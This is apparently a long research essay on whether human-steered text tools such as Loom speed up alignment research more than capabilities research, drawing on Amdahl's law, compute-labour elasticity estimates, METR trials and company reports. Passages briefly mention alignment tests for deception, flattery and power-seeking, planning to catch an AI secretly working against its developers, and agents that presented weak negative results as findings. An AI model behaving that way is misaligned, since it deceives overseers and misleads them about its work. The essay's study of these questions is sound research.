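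A reader who defended work on strong models made the claim more specific. Researchers can't make sense of what the parts of a small image network trained on handwritten digits detect, but they mostly can in deeper networks trained on large collections of photographs. So some sequential work on understanding models can't start until the models are good enough. The reader concluded that the question is which level of capability teaches the most for the time it uses up. This is a better question than whether stronger models help at all, but the argument mainly justifies studying models that already exist. A tool builder would still have to show that the next level is worth reaching early.

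Another reader proposed measuring a different interval, from when people broadly understand what will lead to AGI until strong superintelligence arrives. They valued each doubling of that interval at very roughly 0.5 to 1% of the whole future, and thought that building systems close to the limit of what is possible could lengthen it. A second reader asked why such work wouldn't bring the interval's end forward as much as its beginning. A third expected the interval to be negative, because people would build superintelligence before understanding what was in it.

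### A small tool and a large industry

A tool made by a few people may barely affect c, because the AI industry is so much larger than the alignment field. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that, in principle, even an innovation that speeds up safe AI twice as much as AI in general would probably be a bad idea, unless safe AI required it. But the commenter thought the safety field was so small that a modest absolute gain for it should matter more than a fairly large change in the pace of everything else.

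Suppose a tool makes each user 1.4 times as productive, and a field's pace is the average over its researchers. If half of alignment researchers use the tool, a is 1.2. If one capabilities researcher in a hundred uses it, c is 1.004, and dangerous AI that was twenty years away arrives about a month earlier. The harm is then almost zero, even for treaties. But if the technique behind the tool becomes standard and half of capabilities researchers adopt it, c is also 1.2 and dangerous AI arrives more than three years earlier. The harm depends much more on how far the technique spreads than on how many people built the tool.

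Soares argues that, in research generally, a mainstream advance usually changes little because somebody else would have had the same idea a few months or years later. He thinks stranger research is less likely to speed up AI, but may speed it up by a lot if it does. He wants people doing either kind to be careful about publishing.

If the industry would otherwise have found a technique D years later, releasing it now brings dangerous AI forward by D × (1 − 1/c) years. With c = 1.2 and D = 2, that is four months. Two years is about the lead that janus claims for understanding chain-of-thought prompting. But if alignment researchers would also have learned the technique from the industry at that point, the benefit to alignment shrinks in the same way. The tool then matters less for both fields, without favouring alignment.

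A tool favours alignment if its builders can use it while keeping it from the industry. But if the tool helps both fields equally, they have to keep it secret for a long time for alignment to be ready in time. In the example where the tool doubles both speeds, alignment is ready in year 15. Dangerous AI arrives in year 10 if the tool leaks immediately, and in year 11 if it stays secret for two years. The builders would have to keep it secret for ten years to delay dangerous AI until year 15.

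## Do research limited by computing power and research limited by ideas gain equally?

The last section used invented numbers for a and c, the factors by which a tool speeds up alignment and capabilities research. *Cyborgism* gives the usual reason to expect a to be larger, which is that alignment researchers work more in words and capabilities researchers more through experiments. The builder of another human-steered text tool later added on LessWrong that capabilities researchers already have good coding tools, so a tool for reading and writing offers them less.

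Research is compute-bound if its pace depends mainly on how many experiments the available chips can run, and ideation-bound if its pace depends mainly on how fast people come up with, express and judge ideas. If capabilities research is compute-bound and alignment research is ideation-bound, a tool that only helps with ideas should speed up alignment research more.

### How much of the work the tool touches

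Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, turns this into numbers. Suppose a project takes one unit of time without the tool. The tool speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − f, and the part the tool touches now takes f/s. The whole project takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the speed-up is

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

A tool that doubles the speed of reading, writing and working out ideas (s = 2) would make a capabilities project 1.11 times as fast if those activities fill 20% of it, and an alignment project 1.54 times as fast if they fill 70%. The ratio a/c is then about 1.38, slightly below the 1.5 that the last section's example needed.

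The formula also limits the speed-up to 1/(1 − f), because even an infinitely fast tool can't shorten the work it doesn't touch. The limit is 1.25 for the capabilities project and 3.33 for the alignment project. On this model, alignment's advantage grows as text tools improve.

The shares of 20% and 70% are illustrative, and real shares are harder to estimate than they look. The relevant share is of elapsed time, which can differ a lot from the share of working hours. If a researcher writes up her next plan while an experiment runs, writing it twice as fast won't finish the project sooner, because she still has to wait for the result. In a lab where people spend much of the week waiting for chips, f could be close to zero even though the staff write all day, which strengthens the case for alignment.

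But Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher does the same work as before, only faster. It leaves out the possibility that the tool helps her do better work.

### Choosing better experiments

Suppose a lab's chips can run 100 experiments a month, and ten of them lead to a useful improvement. If a tool helps the staff choose experiments more carefully and thirteen now lead to one, the lab makes 1.3 times as much progress, even though each experiment takes as long as before and the staff save no time. That is more than 1.25, the maximum gain from an infinitely fast tool under Amdahl's law. If alignment still gains 1.54, the ratio a/c falls from 1.38 to 1.18.

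So the scarcity of compute, which was the reason to think a text tool would do little for capabilities research, also makes it more valuable to choose experiments well. Unlike a lab with chips to spare, which can try its mediocre ideas too, a lab short of chips loses the chance to run another experiment each time it chooses badly.

Raising the hit rate from 10% to 13% takes little judgement if ideas are easy to generate. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a researcher, going on first impressions, keeps 54% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas she keeps 54 good and 360 bad, so 13% of those she keeps are good. To fill 100 experimental slots this way she needs about 240 ideas instead of 100, and Loom can easily produce the additional 140.

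This assumes that the tool's ideas are as good on average as her own, and that she already has enough ideas to choose from. Many labs may have more ideas than they can try. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, one of whom described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Where there is a backlog, more ideas add little, and only better judgement about which to try would raise the hit rate.

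The interviewees disagreed about how much could be gained from better judgement. One thought that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so better judgement could help researchers pick more of the valuable ones. Forethought, a research organisation, also reports eight AI researchers' guesses about how fast progress would be if everyone in a lab were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. These are opinions, and the comparison covers every kind of skill, not just judgement, but they suggest that researchers' ability matters a great deal in this field.

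Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* likewise separates the two effects. It treats adding researchers and improving their "research taste", or sense of which experiments are worth running, as different ways to speed up research.

According to a forum comment on automating machine-learning research, researchers build up taste by watching experiments, and it goes stale as the field moves on. Reasoning alone can't replace this experience, on this view, because thinking longer about an experiment's design brings quickly diminishing returns. If so, a text tool may not supply much taste. It would help most with recalling, combining and wording ideas, and the companies that run the most experiments would still have the best judgement. A rise of 30% is therefore possible, but nobody has measured it for a tool like Loom.

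### Replacing chips with thought

Economists have a more general way to describe the limit that chips set. They ask how easily one input to production can replace another, and measure the answer with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, a company that keeps its costs down will raise its compute per employee by σ%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and researchers' labour L in a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

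Y = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Y is effective research effort, K is compute, L is labour, γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits output no matter how much there is of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

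Suppose a lab starts with K = L = 1 and doubles its labour while its chips stay the same. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, so Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33. The table gives other cases.

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 2, equal weights | Labour × 2, labour's weight one third | Labour × 100, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
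| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 30 |

When labour doubles, it hardly matters whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2, and the weight of labour matters about as much. The elasticity matters much more in the last column, where a hundred times the labour doubles output if the elasticity is 0.5 and multiplies it by thirty if it is 2.

Most writing on this question is about that last column. It describes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems replace the researchers and improve their own algorithms, speeding up AI progress without more chips. A human-steered tool is at the other end of the scale. If it doubles the speed of a fifth of the staff's work, it raises L by a factor of 1.11, and with equal weights output rises by about 5% at any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. The gain would disappear only if chips and labour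 were close to perfect complements.

With c at 1.05, and alignment research needing almost no chips, the ratio a/c would be about 1.46. But L in this formula measures the amount of thinking, and the hit rate depends on its quality. Choosing better experiments makes each chip-hour yield more, which has the same effect as buying more chips, the thing a compute-bound lab wants most. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note that Forethought describes as rough, makes a related point. Economic estimates of the elasticity come from cases where firms hired more workers, so they are weak evidence about what happens when the workers get smarter.

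### What the estimates measure

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ for AI companies. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 27 company-years from 2014 to 2024, they tested whether compute per employee rose when wages rose relative to the price of compute. In their first model, σ is 2.58, so labour easily replaces compute.

Their second model replaces the number of chips with the number of experiments that can be run near the size of the largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more compute, so the same chips allow fewer of them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that additional thinking adds nothing without additional frontier-scale experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite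 answers, depending on whether the scarce input is measured in chips or experiments.

Neither number is firm, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but it probably changed. The assumption is a bigger problem in the second model, where it makes research compute per employee a fixed fraction of training compute per employee. The regression already holds training compute constant, so only the number of staff is left to vary with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong", since the assumption in effect keeps the number of frontier experiments constant.

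The first model is fragile too. When they calculated the price of compute differently, its elasticity fell to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They call their robustness checks qualitatively similar, but this change takes the elasticity below 1, the line between substitutes and complements in their theory. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

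Better evidence exists on how companies spend their compute. The research organisation Epoch AI used reports of OpenAI's finances to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. Using stock-market filings, they found that the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, models the companies never released, and other research.

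The OpenAI figures come from documents that journalists saw, and those for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. The costs of the final runs are estimates. For GPT-4.5, the largest run, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high figure would leave well over half of the $5 billion for other work. MiniMax's share is less certain, because a single video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training compute.

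These shares don't determine the elasticity, but they suggest how much a better hit rate could be worth. If OpenAI spent $4.5 billion in 2024 on finding out what works, a 30% better hit rate would have been worth up to $1.35 billion of additional compute, and less than that because some of the money went on things other than experiments. Still, a company limited by compute has a strong reason to adopt anything that helps it choose better experiments, including a tool that alignment researchers built.

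Other attempts to estimate the elasticity rely on analogy or judgement. In the Forethought note, sceptics of a software intelligence explosion cite 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that would limit AI progress to about six times today's pace, however many researchers were added. Forethought thinks the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. It argues that researchers can learn from smaller experiments, and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more of them. It also makes a good point against Whitfill and Wu's second model. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it didn't.

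The interviews are a rough check on these numbers. Forethought asked the five researchers to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. In the CES formula with equal weights, those speedups correspond to elasticities between 0.5 and a little over 0.9. Five people recruited through professional contacts in March 2024 can't settle the matter, but all their guesses imply that labour replaces chips less easily than the 2.58 estimate suggests.

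The relative weights of compute and research labour are also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the weight of compute at about two thirds, which cuts the estimated return to research labour by about two thirds. They want companies to randomly assign compute budgets to teams and measure the effect on their output.

*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* adds that the CES function describes a single period. It leaves out the fact that a more efficient algorithm found this year lets the same chips do more next year. A modest gain from a text tool could therefore grow over time, whatever the elasticity. Gains from some alignment ideas could also grow this way, but an efficient algorithm helps as soon as the next experiment runs.

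The most thorough recent treatment is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). The group, which includes Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's earlier findings on substitutability "inconclusive". By their rough calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The estimate for the period since early 2025 is about 9%, based on a 16-point rise in the index and a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported speed-up is very likely too high.

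They also note that research output rises by less than staff productivity, because labour is only one of the inputs. If labour has a weight of one third and the elasticity is 1, making staff four times as productive raises output by only 1.59 times, or about 3% per point. Capabilities research still benefits from help with thinking, and spillover does harm whenever c is above 1, long before progress becomes self-sustaining.

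OpenAI's allocation of computing power suggests that thinking is valuable even when chips are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite its July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company wouldn't give up chips that could run experiments unless it valued the additional labour. But that labour was writing code, so the figure doesn't show how much computing power OpenAI would give up for better ideas.

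Better evidence would have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much they spend running models as research labour, compared with staff and experiments. They would like an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Newer theory hasn't supplied the missing evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves out limits on experimental compute and models only how AI labour replaces human labour.

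### How much of alignment research is limited by ideas?

The other half of the argument is that alignment research is mostly verbal work. A forum commenter disagrees, saying that most of the alignment work they find interesting is machine-learning research, as is most capabilities work. The commenter thinks the two differ only slightly in kind, so language models should speed them up about equally.

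Everything said above about capabilities research applies to this part of alignment too. An alignment team that trains models also waits for chips and gains from choosing its experiments better, so a text tool should have roughly the same effect on both kinds of research.

That leaves the conceptual and mathematical work. Part of it is agent foundations, which studies in theory what it means for a system to have goals and reason about them. Another part is planning, such as deciding how to catch an AI system that is secretly working against its developers. The commenter estimated that 60 to 90% of that kind of planning is communication, which means writing ideas up clearly and finding the right way to frame them. By Amdahl's law, a tool that doubled the speed of the communication alone would make the planning 1.43 to 1.82 times as fast. But an ordinary chat assistant can help with much of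 that writing, so the gain isn't a reason to build Loom in particular.

Suppose 70% of alignment research resembles capabilities research and speeds up by a factor of 1.11, while the other 30% speeds up by 1.54. The average speedup for alignment is then 1.24, and a/c, alignment's speedup divided by capabilities', is only 1.12, compared with 1.38 when all alignment research was assumed to be wordy. If a better hit rate raises the speedup for machine-learning research in both fields to 1.3, the ratio falls to about 1.05. The 70:30 split is a guess, but any substantial share of machine learning within alignment research pulls the ratio towards 1.

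Conceptual researchers could also raise their hit rate by choosing better questions, but it is hard for them to find out which questions were better. A capabilities researcher with too many ideas can run small tests and keep what works. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less where they are hard to check, such as new model designs. Much conceptual alignment work can be judged only by other people's opinions. A tool that triples the number of ideas may therefore give a theorist three times as much to read without making it easier to choose among them.

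Some capabilities research is also limited mainly by ideas, and this is the part closest to what Loom's users do. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that abundant labour could lead to better prompts and scaffolding, the software around a model that feeds it context and chooses among its outputs. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with some additional training, takes so little compute that the interviewee thought talent limits it more than chips do. For work like this the share f is much higher than 20%, so alignment's advantage under Amdahl's law shrinks or disappears.

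An average over the field may still be the wrong measure. If Nate Soares is right that long chains of theoretical work decide when alignment is finished, speeding up theory matters more than speeding up everything else. That favors the tool only if it speeds up theoretical thinking, and the commenter rated language models lowest there, calling them "pretty worthless" for the thinking itself. The rating is about earlier models and may be out of date, but the result depends heavily on it. A tool that speeds up 70% of a theorist's work by only a tenth makes her 1.07 times as fast overall. Capabilities researchers become 1.11 times as fast with a tool that doubles the speed of a fifth of their work.

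## What has been measured of the help language models give each kind of research?

*Cyborgism* supports its claim that Loom helps with janus's account of working with GPT-3, and reports no experiment comparing researchers who use the tool with researchers who don't. Existing measurements are of other tools, mostly coding assistants and agents, and cover capabilities work better than alignment work.

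### janus's testimony

janus got little direct help from GPT-3, partly because its base versions were not good enough for technical work such as formalising ideas, though janus expected their successors to be. Another reason, according to janus, is that contributing directly to alignment research is hard, and a stronger model wouldn't change that.

One detail in *Cyborgism* suggests that a shortage of ideas was not the main problem. It became a running joke that janus would respond to a collaborator's idea by saying GPT had suggested it days, weeks or months earlier, and janus says this was basically true. So GPT could produce ideas that a capable colleague would also have, but at least some seem to have led nowhere until a person proposed them.

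Instead, janus came to understand models better and noticed oddities that other people missed, such as the way trained models collapse into a narrow range of outputs. The long sessions also supplied the concepts behind *Simulators*, although GPT-3 helped little with writing it. Because janus had every reason to praise the method, the admission that it gave little direct help is credible. The indirect gain is harder to judge because nobody measured it.

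Other first-hand reports have the same weakness. For example, the alignment theorist Abram Demski wrote in 2024 that models helped him much more with code than with alignment.

### Experiments on programmers

People can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI tools, mainly a code editor with Claude built in. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

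Those tools are now old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. When they could use AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time, making them 1.22 times as fast, and the new ones took 4% less, making them 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include no change, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

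METR considers this second set of results unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore lacks many of the people and tasks for which AI helps most. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

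Even the original trial was too small to detect the effects that matter for comparing alignment with capabilities, which in the last section's examples were often speed-ups of only 7% or 11%. Its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, or about 18 points either side of the estimate. If the interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks, reducing it to 5 points either side would take about 14 times as many tasks, or roughly 3,400. Nobody could run a trial that large on alignment theorists, because there are few of them and their projects last months.

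### What AI companies report about their own research

Most figures about capabilities research come from the companies that do it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At that level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share had been below 1% in February. Anthropic calculated it from internal records, including Slack messages.

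This figure describes who does the work, not how much faster it goes. A company that hands a quarter of its tasks to agents and then waits for chips may gain very little. Anthropic's statements about pace are more modest. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, quotes the company's April 2026 document on its model Mythos Preview, which says that AI had fallen well short of a sustained doubling of the pace of progress and that the gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". In August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic hasn't published its method for estimating the pace, so outsiders can't check it.

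Kwa estimated the gain in research output from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, AI helps with nothing else, and coding and other work combine as K and L do in the CES formula when σ = 1, then research output per person rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If the new code is also 1.83 times as wordy, a figure Kwa takes loosely from the first METR trial, the estimates fall to between 1.84 and 2.08. These are Kwa's own views, and others at METR disagree.

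Kwa's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's because research depends on chips as well as staff. By one rule of thumb that Kwa cites, making staff 2.83 times as productive makes research only 1.77 times as fast overall.

People's own estimates are higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates for the increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was asked. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

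The most detailed account of how researchers use agents is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them on average than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although its supply of chips had also grown. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half still required at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded.

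OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. All the types had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the tokens. That fraction may understate the agents' role in planning, since a decision about what to research next may take only a sentence. Still, OpenAI says that people set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which agrees with Anthropic's remark about judgement.

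Epoch AI made a partial outside check using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer working without AI would need to reproduce each accepted change. Individual contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work on a small but growing share of days. The check doesn't depend on OpenAI's own account, but it depends on AI models' estimates and measures programming rather than research.

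### Alignment problems that a test can score

Agents already do much of what a research team would do on alignment problems that have standard tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten problems, including flattery of users, deception, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and submit it for scoring. The agents could see what the others had tried.

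On each test, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

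The agents' best methods beat the untrained model on all ten problems, including on a test the agents never saw. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

That result doesn't give a speed-up factor for alignment research, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The best of many noisy scores is biased upward. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they warn that the strongest alignment researchers, who have more time and resources, might do better. The result still shows that agents can do a useful part of alignment research for about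 $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers were paid.

Their next experiment comes closer to testing cyborgism's claim that human direction adds something. They started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. On these problems, where a test could score the result, the two groups did about equally well. But a person using Loom steers far more often than once at the start, and people had already made the most important choices in this experiment by picking the problems and the tests.

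Chen and colleagues also tried a method much like janus's, which generates many continuations and keeps the good ones, but with a model as the judge. Without this step, the agents tended to settle on one approach. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on better answers it had written itself. In two further runs, an agent could proceed only with a method that another model rated as sufficiently new. This raised the novelty score of the winning method from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, well above the human ideas at 36 and 41. In simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery, so greater novelty didn't always mean better results.

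### Questions that no test can score

Agents also do well on capabilities problems that have a clear score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list examples in which agents beat human experts, such as making small language models train faster. They wanted to know how agents perform when success can't be reduced to a number.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full web access to write its own paper on each question. The people who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

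The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the original researchers had taken, but they failed at deciding how to pursue them. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

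Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the AI reviewers never recommended accepting the drafts in dozens of rounds, so the verdict probably doesn't just reflect the graders' taste.

The result partly supports Kees and janus. The agents lacked the ability to tell a promising direction from a poor one and to turn back, which a person supplies in Loom. But Kirgis and colleagues had no group of people using a tool, so the experiment can't show that adding a person would have produced a good paper.

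Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success and experts may disagree about the answer. For example, an alignment researcher may want to know whether a powerful model would behave badly in a situation that is too dangerous to try, so she has to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves. They don't measure the difference between the two fields.

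They also warn that training models to satisfy human reviewers leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least able to see. Picking branches by hand could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose one continuation in twenty contains a sound insight and another one in twenty contains an error that the reader mistakes for an insight. A batch of a hundred then gives her about five of each, so half of what she keeps is wrong. A larger batch gives her more to keep, but half of it is still wrong. She would feel much more productive than she was, as the programmers in the first METR trial did.

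### How far the results apply to Loom

| Task | Who steers | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment ideas with GPT-3 in Loom | Human, every paragraph | Little direct help, better understanding of models (testimony) | *Cyborgism* |
| Programming, early 2025 | Human, with an assistant | 0.84 times as fast (randomised trial) | Becker and colleagues |
| Programming, from August 2025 | Human, increasingly through agents | 1.04 to 1.22 times as fast, probably too low | METR |
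| Research at Anthropic, 2026 | Human, through agents | About 2.5 times the output per researcher (estimated from code) | Kwa |
| Overall pace of Anthropic's AI research, 2026 | Human, through agents | Faster, but less than twice as fast (self-reported) | Benzinga |
| Alignment problems with tests | Agent, on tests chosen by humans | Beat the best one-shot human idea on 7 of 7 problems | Chen and colleagues |
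| Open-ended AI research | Agent | 0 of 2 papers good enough to publish | Kirgis and colleagues |

Much of what agents add comes from working unsupervised, which Loom can't do because it stops whenever its user stops reading. If she reads 250 words a minute and each batch holds five 100-word continuations, each choice takes two minutes. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she could make 240 choices and keep 24,000 words. She can't get three days of work from Loom for every day of her own, as OpenAI's researchers do with agents.

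The experiments also all used models that developers had trained to be assistants, and Kees and janus expect base models to produce more varied ideas. The agents tended to settle on one approach, which fits that expectation, although Chen and colleagues think the published literature caused this. They also found that agents with a wider range of ideas didn't score higher. Variety may matter more where no test can identify the best idea, but nobody has measured that.

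A tool's measured effect also depends on the user's skill. Because janus needed months to master Loom, a trial that gave it to newcomers for a week might find that it slowed them down, but that result would be weak evidence about what an expert could do with it.

Loom's users can't trust their sense of how much it helps any more than the programmers could, and the amount of text it produces isn't a good measure either. Much of janus's 10,000-page tree may have little value, and so may much of the code in Anthropic's eightfold increase.

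Kirgis and colleagues' method could supply some of the missing evidence. Experimenters could give the question from an unpublished alignment paper to three groups of researchers, one with Loom, one with a chat assistant and one with neither. The people who wrote the paper would grade the results without knowing which group produced them. Repeating this with a capabilities paper would give a first estimate of whether alignment research gains more. The experiment would still be small, since an expert needs days to grade each paper.

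### What the results imply for the ratio

No row of the table compares the same tool on both kinds of research, so a/c has to come from assumptions. For agents, suppose that capabilities research now runs 1.5 times as fast, which is between no gain and the doubling that Anthropic denies. Suppose also that the 70% of alignment research that resembles capabilities research speeds up just as much, and that the conceptual 30% speeds up by 0 to 10%. Alignment research as a whole then runs 1.35 to 1.38 times as fast, so a/c is about 0.9 and agents help capabilities research more. If Soares is right that long chains of theory decide when alignment is finished, only the conceptual speedup counts and a/c falls to about 0.7.

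One figure from Anthropic, however, suggests that AI may do a larger share of safety work than of capabilities work. The Business Times reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, but about 12% of the power used for research that AI carried out. The figure covers only one week and measures computing power, not results. The difference could also arise because capabilities teams spend more of their chips on large training runs.

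If agents do speed up other research more than alignment theory, that is a reason to want a tool that helps theorists think, but it isn't evidence that Loom is that tool or that only theorists would benefit from it. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already have agents to write their code, but they still decide for themselves which ideas are worth pursuing. Alignment theorists need help with the same judgement. A hand-steered model good enough to improve it would help theorists with most of their work, and would also help the companies with the part of their research that agents have sped up least.

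## Can a tool be made that helps only alignment research?

Kees and janus hoped that some methods might be inherently useful only for alignment, though they didn't count on finding one. Nobody would need to keep such a method secret. By the break-even arithmetic, it would be worth having even if its effect was small, because it would leave the pace of capabilities research unchanged (c = 1). Since then, researchers have mostly debated a related idea, making language models themselves better at the kinds of thinking that alignment research needs.

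### Good at code, bad at theory

In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), the theorist Abram Demski reports that chat models helped him more with code than with alignment. He was mostly using versions of Claude before Claude 3. When a model wrote bad code, he could keep pointing out the faults until the code worked, but when he asked about the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety, his own subject, he got "garbage". This puzzled him because the two tasks seem alike. Both turn a description in ordinary language into a formal one, either a program or a set of axioms.

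He thought that models see far less mathematical philosophy than code in training, and that philosophy may be harder, but that neither fully explained the difference. He also blamed the models' habit of agreeing enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarising his own points back to him. In a footnote he added that models may help beginners more than experts, and that he is a worse programmer than he is a safety researcher. If so, his experience is little evidence of a difference between the two fields, since an expert in training models might find the same assistant just as useless for her hardest questions.

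A reader asked Demski whether he had tried giving a base model part of an alignment paper to continue. He had written openings of papers that he wanted to read, but the model's continuations weren't good enough to interest him. Another reader never got useful results from long conversations, and did better by rephrasing a single question and regenerating the answer several times. This is a form of branch selection, but it doesn't involve building a tree. Models have improved since. In 2026, a researcher who was writing alignment tests with Claude Opus 4.5 and then 4.6 reported working much faster. The researcher still supplied most of the ideas, but had begun to adopt one of Claude's occasionally.

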